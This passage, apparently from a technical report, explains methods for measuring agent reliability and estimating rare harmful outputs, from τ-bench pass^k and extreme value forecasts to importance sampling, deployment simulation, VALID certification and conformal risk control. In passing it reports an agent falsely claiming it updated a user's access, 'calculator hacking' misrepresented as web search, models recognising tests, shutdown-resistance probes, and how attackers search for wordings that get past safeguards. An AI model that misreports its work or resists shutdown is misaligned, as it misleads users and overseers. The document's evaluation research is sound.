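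### Repeated success in customer-service tests

The best-known test of how consistently agents handle customer-service tasks is *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy and uses software tools to change a database of orders. A program then checks whether the database matches the only correct result and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

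Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any *k*:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

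That drop would have been even larger if every task had been equally hard, because the probability of eight successes in a row at 61% each is only 2%. The actual figure was 25% because GPT-4o nearly always succeeded at some tasks and often failed at others. The same average success rate can therefore come from very different patterns of failure.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows these patterns in more detail, using a newer and larger test. Each model had 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The table shows some of the results.

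| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but did only 13% of them reliably. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is much more consistent, in both failure and success. A company might prefer this consistency, because it could identify the kinds of task that always fail and send those to its staff.

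Most of the failures would have looked like successes to a company that watched only the conversations. Across 12 models, 85% of the failed attempts ended normally, with a final reply and no open question. In one of them, a bank employee asked for permission to edit records in an internal system. The agent's request to the system returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated his access. Under Zhao's example, a false report like this would count as a severe failure.

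Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score for a task is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

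Li and colleagues included newer models and got more encouraging results. The number of tasks with 20 successes rose from 70 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 241 for Opus 5. Progress has been uneven, though, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached only 82, fewer than GPT-5.4.

Scores on harder tests are also rising quickly. In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a set of banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet might ask to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best model succeeded 25.5% of the time on one attempt, and no model succeeded on four attempts in a row more than 13.4% of the time. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed, the best result was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Sierra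 later estimated that scores could still rise by about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%. In the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, about double the best score in March.

Even these tests, in which a program checks a database, have had grading problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Correcting for this improved the models' accuracy significantly. Sierra has since fixed the older tasks in a new version of the benchmark. The program can also pass an agent that broke the rules. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent issues a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which violates the policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

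A company can't use these scores to predict how its own assistant will perform. The researchers chose demanding tasks, a model plays the customer, and a trivial mistake can count as much as a serious one. An operational profile with many simple questions would give a much higher success rate.

Twenty attempts are also too few for a strong claim about any single task. If an agent succeeds in all 20, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at that task is still 14%. Testers would have to run the same task 119 times without a failure to get the bound below Zhao's 2.5%.

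## Estimating the rate of rare harmful outputs

A limit of 2.5% is much too loose for replies that could get someone hurt. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day, and its model gives a harmful reply to only one request in a million. The provider should expect one harmful reply a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

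If a model responds harmfully to one request in a million, a service handling a million requests a day has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in a week. At a billion requests a day, the same rate means about 1,000 harmful replies every day. Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to become prominent in public use.

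By the 3/n rule, a provider would need three million graded replies with no harmful outputs to support a claim that at most one reply in a million is harmful. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer replies, mainly by extrapolating from near misses, or by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

### Rare queries and rare replies

A harmful output can be rare because few queries lead to it, or because the queries that lead to it do so only occasionally. The elicitation probability is the probability that a model's sampled response to a given query shows a specified behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the queries users send.

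Two very different models can have the same average failure rate of one in a million. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query. The other might always fail on one query in a million and never on the rest, so anyone who finds one of those queries can make the model fail every time.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how a model would respond to tens of thousands of queries after testing it on as few as 100. An ordinary test records only whether each reply was harmful, so a query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks the same as one that it always refuses. The two queries differ in their elicitation probability, which is the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular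 sentence, testers can calculate this probability directly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Otherwise, they have to sample many replies to the same query and count the harmful ones.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out the very small probabilities. They then rank the test queries by score. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about ten in 1,000 score as high as the tenth. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

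ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Q(n) is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* queries.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the probability by the same amount. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, which is a factor of 1.5. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for one in 100,000. If the worst query in a test of 1,000 draws a harmful reply about once in 10,000 tries, the worst of 100,000 user queries would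 draw one about once in 60.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the line holds at high scores. They support this choice partly by analogy with how a model's average error falls predictably as its training grows. The theory doesn't establish that language models follow this pattern, or that ten scores from a small test are extreme enough for the line to apply, so both need to be tested by experiment.

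### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown, to see whether it would choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere.

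The table shows the average factor by which the forecasts were off, calculated from the published errors, which are in powers of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Average miss | Average miss of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
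| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The average error was a factor of 47, but the errors were very uneven. For dangerous instructions, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the result were tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and result was less than two percentage points. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

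Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 10,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 140 when based on 100 test queries, and about 19 when based on 1,000.

These experiments mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and checked them for a keyword. These forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5. When no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but a later query did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases.

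The longest forecasts used 100 test queries to predict behaviour over 90,000 later ones, an extrapolation of almost three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the trend could continue beyond that, but checking would take millions or billions of queries. A provider that used 1,000 test queries to forecast behaviour over a billion requests would be extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as the study tested.

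### A kind of query missing from the test

The queries about each substance all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were less varied than queries from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that any one prompt would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

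The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, and a better forecasting formula can't fix this because scores on ordinary prompts may carry little information about the rare kind.

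Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tuned small models to make the forecast more accurate. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. However, it needs examples of the rare prompts, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

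### Repeating the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the queries fixed and studied the replies. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, the wordings people use to get round a model's safety training. They sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each of five open models, almost 16 million in total, and used another model to grade them. For comparison, they also generated one reply to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step.

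| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply out of 10,000, not the share of replies that were harmful. For about three quarters of these requests, then, whether the model refused was a matter of chance. A provider that tried each request once would have missed nearly all of them.

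The count is sensitive to grader error. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies on average, 63% of requests would be in the last column by mistake. The grader was more reliable than that on at least one model, because it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's replies to 82% of the requests, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 for that model.

### Importance sampling

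Sampling 10,000 replies to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a long-established statistical method. They drew replies from a variant of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then gave each reply a weight to correct for this. If *p(x)* is the probability that the original model gives reply *x*, *q(x)* is the probability that the variant gives it, and *h(x)* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

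(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and the variant gives it with probability 0.2. Each time the variant gives that reply, testers count it as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. Among 500 replies from the variant, about 100 will be harmful. They add up to 0.05 of a failure, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. If testers had drawn 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

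The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but a single run can be misleading. If the original model also gives a second harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and the variant gives it with probability only 0.00001, the true failure rate is 0.0002. In 99.5% of runs of 500, the second reply never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 10 and makes the estimate about a hundred times too high. A tester who saw several results near 0.0001 would have no reason to doubt them.

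In practice, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The reduction was much smaller than in the simple example, where 500 weighted replies are as informative as 1.25 million ordinary ones, presumably because real replies are long and varied, so their weights differ a great deal. Angell and colleagues also tested two of the models for sycophancy and made-up facts, using harmless but leading questions, and again needed only about 5% as many samples as direct sampling.

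These estimates could be checked only where failures were common enough to appear in 10,000 direct samples. For one request, the method gave Phi-4 a harm probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any practical number of direct samples. Estimates this low depend on the variant having covered every way the model could fail.

### Small changes of wording

A precise estimate for one query is also a poor predictor of the probability of harm for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Many rewordings changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability of harm was about one in a million, but the worst of the 25 rewordings raised it to 19%.

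To say anything about users, testers therefore need estimates for many queries. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is no higher than some threshold τ. If users send *n* queries of the same kind, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 99.9% of test queries are below a threshold of 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets.

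Their method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which a shop that rents the model doesn't have.

### Working towards a failure in stages

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of fairly common events. Their method needs only prompts and replies. They start with a random set of prompts, keep the fraction that came closest to causing the failure, and change those prompts slightly to get a new set that is at least as close. They repeat this until some prompts cause the failure. If each stage keeps the closest tenth, and a fifth of the prompts cause the failure after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

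Eshra and colleagues successfully used the method to estimate how often a prompt makes GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an extremely long reply, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts by converting random numbers into text using another model's vocabulary, and changing that other model substantially changed the estimated probabilities. They therefore describe their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

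Estimates for even rarer events can be too low or too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used small models to compare estimation methods for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu found that the best choice of method depends on whether an underestimate or an overestimate is worse. A provider and its customer might well disagree about which is worse, since an estimate of zero would help to sell the model.

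### Predictions and real traffic

Jones et al. and Angell et al. checked their forecasts against more queries from the same artificial source, so these checks don't show whether such forecasts hold for actual users. The best evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with what happens in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

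These are rates of sensitive conversations, not of harmful replies. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real traffic, but it didn't publish the rate itself. On a set of difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies were satisfactory. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 0.05% of messages would give 45 bad replies per million messages. That is probably too high, because OpenAI selected the test conversations for their difficulty and warned that their error rates don't represent average traffic. It also warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures significantly.

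In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described a more direct check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and grades it. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model, which OpenAI compares with the rate in real traffic after the release. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, in about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

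The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly accurate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

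The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could do well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in one model after another. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons where rates changed substantially, which are the cases where a provider most needs a forecast.

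The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a web search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimated that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They filed their first predictions before the release of GPT-5.4 and revised them six weeks later, after improving the simulation but before looking at the results. The test was therefore blind, but the revised predictions were not strictly made in advance.

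Replaying real conversations also avoids the problem that models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests. It also labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of simulated ones.

The simulation counts failures, so it can't measure the rarest ones. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did with replies. So far, predictions have held up in real traffic only for failures that occur a few times in 100,000 messages,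 not for those that occur once in a million or less.

The sample also left out conversations from businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so it would not have included the shop's refund assistant. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried replacing recent traffic with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is good enough for a rough independent check.

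### People who search for failures

All these rates are averages over some source of queries. They describe what happens to users who send similar queries, not to someone who is looking for a failure.

Suppose that one query in ten million contains a wording that always defeats a model's safeguards, and that no other query defeats them. The failure rate is then one in ten million, which would meet almost any target, but a user who knows the wording can cause a failure every time.

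Users who don't know such a wording can search for one. The simplest approach is to keep sending the same query. If its elicitation probability is one in 10,000, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply, and sending it 30,000 times gives a 95% chance. Rewording the query can be faster, since the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings was sometimes thousands of times more likely than the original to produce a harmful reply.

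Jones and colleagues used queries that sought dangerous instructions, but they drew them from a fixed source and didn't adapt them to the model's replies. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, is closer to what those adversaries do. It can find the worst failures, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, it doesn't give their probability. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A provider therefore needs both kinds of test and should report the results separately.

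Attackers can also raise the average failure rate. Suppose a provider has correctly estimated its failure rate at one in a million, and somebody then posts a prompt online that produces a harmful output half the time. If one request in 10,000 is a copy of that prompt, the failure rate rises to about 51 in a million.

### Wording a promise

A count from sampled traffic is the best basis for a contractual promise. A provider could promise that no more than 50 in 100,000 randomly sampled replies a month will deceive the user about tools, as judged by a named grader, and pay a credit if the count is higher. Since the traffic is private, an independent auditor might have to do the counting. The provider would be wise to promise a rate well above its forecast, because OpenAI's worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It would also have to allow for changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues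 found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

Importance sampling suits a narrower promise about a fixed list of questions. The provider could state that a pinned version of the model, with given settings, has an average harm probability below one in 10,000 on 300 listed questions. A customer might require this before accepting a new version. An auditor with access to the weights could repeat the calculation. The result would have a margin of error, but that margin could be too narrow if the variant used for sampling never produced some kinds of harmful reply. The promise would not cover other questions, or even other wordings of the same ones.

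An extreme value forecast is harder to turn into a promise. It covers far more queries than anyone has tested, but Jones and colleagues don't attach a margin of error to it, and about a third of their main forecasts were too low. It would work better as a trigger for action. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic to see how close a model is to a failure. A contract could require the provider to investigate, or to withdraw a version, once that probability passed an agreed level. Neither side would have to accept the forecast as exact, and the provider would have to act before anyone was harmed.

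None of these promises could cover a user who is determined to make the model fail. A provider could exclude deliberate attacks, as the copyright indemnities exclude claims arising from a customer's own inputs. But dangerous instructions usually harm someone other than the attacker, so this exclusion would be less reasonable than if attackers harmed only themselves. A promise that holds whatever the user types needs a worst-case bound, which sampling can't provide.

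## Restricting a model so that a bound can be proved

A provider can prove a worst-case bound if it limits what its system can output. The shop could limit its assistant to twenty approved paragraphs, but the assistant then couldn't answer a question that the shop's lawyers hadn't foreseen. Researchers have looked for looser restrictions that let a model write its own replies and still allow a proof.

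### A small model that checks a large one

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to keep an assistant on topic even when a user attacks it. In their example, a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud but complies once the user adds a string of odd characters to the request.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A large general model writes the replies. A much smaller guide model, trained from scratch only on text about the permitted subjects, checks them. The guide never sees the user's prompt. The method works as follows:

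1. The large model writes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability that the large model gives this reply to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text.
3. If log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, the user receives the reply. *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *k* is a threshold that the operator sets.
4. Otherwise the software discards the reply and asks the large model for another. After *T* failed attempts it declines to answer.

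The limit grows with *N* because the ratio is a product over tokens, so a good long reply has a larger ratio than a good short one.

If M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system returns *y*, then for every possible prompt *x*

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the user receives *y* only if the large model writes it and the check accepts it. If the check rejects *y* for this prompt, the probability is zero. If the check accepts it, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), because that is the condition for acceptance. The probability in one attempt is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and the probability over at most *T* attempts is at most *T* · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

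Suppose the shop sets *k* to 2 and allows one attempt. The large model's probability may then be up to four times the guide's for each token, or about a million times for a ten-token reply. Suppose the large model writes a ten-token reply about refunds, and gives each token a probability of 0.1 while the guide gives each 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, so the customer gets the reply. For a ten-token reply about tax fraud, the large model again gives each token 0.1, but the guide gives each only 0.01. The ratio is 10 per token, so the software rejects the reply. The probability that a customer receives that reply is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 95 trillion, for any prompt.

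An attacker might find a prompt that makes the large model write the tax-fraud reply half the time. That only raises the ratio, so the software rejects the reply every time. To get the reply through, the attacker needs a prompt for which the large model would write it less than once in 95 trillion tries.

### How many good answers are lost

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, they used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide about a fortieth its size, with 184 million parameters. Training the guide took about two hours on eight chips. The off-topic replies came from a general reading dataset, with the medical categories removed.

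When the researchers set the threshold so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic replies, 95% of the off-topic replies in each test had a bound below one in ten billion. In the medical test, they could also get the bound below one in 100,000 for every off-topic reply in the dataset, but the check then rejected 15% of on-topic replies. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the wrongful rejections over much of the range they tried, while weakening the bound only fivefold.

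The model scored lower under stricter bounds. The large model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. With a bound of one in 100,000 on the probability of each off-topic reply, the score fell to 66.7%. With a bound of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%, a loss of about a third of the correct answers. A question counted as correct if the model picked the right option and the check accepted a prepared written answer, so the scores don't show exactly how many of the model's own replies would have passed the check.

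A shop might accept a 10% loss if the assistant passes those customers to the shop's staff. But the check needs the large model's probability for every token, and a shop that rents its model may not be able to get those probabilities.

### Too many forbidden replies to add up

The bound's main weakness is that it applies to each exact reply separately. Someone can explain tax fraud in an enormous number of ways. Even if each has a probability below one in ten billion, their total probability could still be large.

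Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and could tolerate one forbidden reply a year should aim for a bound of about one in a billion. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any one forbidden reply would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the operator had a list of 10,000 forbidden replies, each with that bound, the combined limit would be about 3,150 a year.

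Adding the theorem's bound over all forbidden replies of *N* tokens limits their total probability to 2^(kN) · T times the probability that the guide alone would produce any of them. For ten tokens and *k* = 2, the multiplier is about a million. For 100 tokens it is about 10⁶⁰, and no amount of testing could show that the guide's own failure rate is small enough to compensate. Emde and colleagues call the total intractable, partly because nobody can describe the set of forbidden replies precisely. They instead use the worst bound in a finite sample, so the operator's certificate covers only the replies in that sample.

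Bounding the total is hard even for a single prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to bound the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful reply, as judged by a chosen classifier. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero for a well-trained model, so the method steers the model towards harmful replies to get a higher bound. Such a lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (2025) also starts from bounds on single prompts, then uses a random sample of prompts to calculate a confidence interval for the share that are risky. The interval covers a whole population of prompts, but it again depends on the sample being representative.

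### On-topic mistakes

VALID restricts the subject of a reply but doesn't check whether the reply is true. The guide for the shop's assistant would have been trained on text about refunds, and "You have 90 days to return it" is an ordinary sentence about refunds. Even if the guide gives "90" a somewhat lower probability than "30", the check will probably accept the sentence. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't align it.

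Ignoring the prompt can also let off-topic answers through. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. The check might accept the same reply to a user who asks how often to shower. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide could detect an answer about showers.

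### Declining to answer when unsure

Conformal methods limit wrong answers by having the system decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest. The operator first collects a calibration set, a sample of questions with known correct answers. The method then uses this set to choose a confidence threshold for answering that keeps the expected rate of wrong answers below a chosen level.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule for choosing the threshold. In the case of an assistant that may decline, let *n* be the number of calibration questions and W(λ) the number that the assistant would answer wrongly if it answered only when its confidence was at least λ. To keep the rate below α, the operator picks the lowest λ for which

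[W(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the shop has 999 graded questions and wants the model to answer no more than 2% of questions incorrectly. The confidence score could be the share of repeated samples that agree. The shop tries four thresholds.

| Confidence needed | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (W + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 960 | 61 | 6.2% |
| 0.7 | 880 | 34 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 790 | 19 | 2.0% |
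| 0.9 | 610 | 7 | 0.8% |

It chooses 0.8, and the assistant passes about a fifth of questions to the staff. A declined question counts as harmless in the 2% figure. Of the questions the assistant answers, it gets 19 in 790 wrong, or 2.4%.

The guarantee requires the next question to be exchangeable with the 999 calibration questions, which means that every order of the 1,000 was equally probable. Independent draws from the same mix of customers satisfy this. The next question is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If the shop could pick a threshold at which at most 20 of them get a wrong answer, the next one would have at most a 2% chance of being among those 20. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the next answer as wrong, because the shop doesn't yet know whether it will be.

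The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is unreliable. If a model makes many self-consistent errors, its confidence score will often be high when it is wrong. The threshold must then be higher, so the assistant will decline more questions.

Very low targets still need very large samples. Even with no wrong answers, the shop needs 49 calibration questions for a target of 2% and 999,999 for a target of one in a million.

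### A promise about the average

Suppose that 95% of the shop's customers ask ordinary questions and get a wrong answer 1% of the time, while the other 5% ask about unwanted gifts and get a wrong answer 21% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%, so the shop's guarantee is valid, but it is of little use to a customer asking about an unwanted gift.

The shop could calibrate gift questions separately if it has enough of them, but it can't keep narrowing the groups until each customer has a guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. When cases differ in a continuous quantity, such as the price of a coat, the calibration set may contain no case exactly like the next one. *Conditional predictive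 inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) restates the consequence for methods that output a set of possible answers, which can give an exact guarantee for every case only by making the set uselessly large.

The 2% is also an average over the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of each diseased area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the rule missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% in a substantial share of the splits.

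### Conformal guarantees for language models

*CARE* (2026) adds a conformal layer to medical summaries written by language models, with one control for made-up statements and another for omissions. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to keep a safety measure within a limit while balancing it against other goals, and needs no access to the models' internals.

A model that is often wrong has to decline often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated the minimum, using a stricter target that applies only to the questions the system answers. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, the best possible system would decline only questions that it was going to get wrong. After it has declined a share *a* of all questions, its error rate on the rest is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Setting this to at most α gives

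a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

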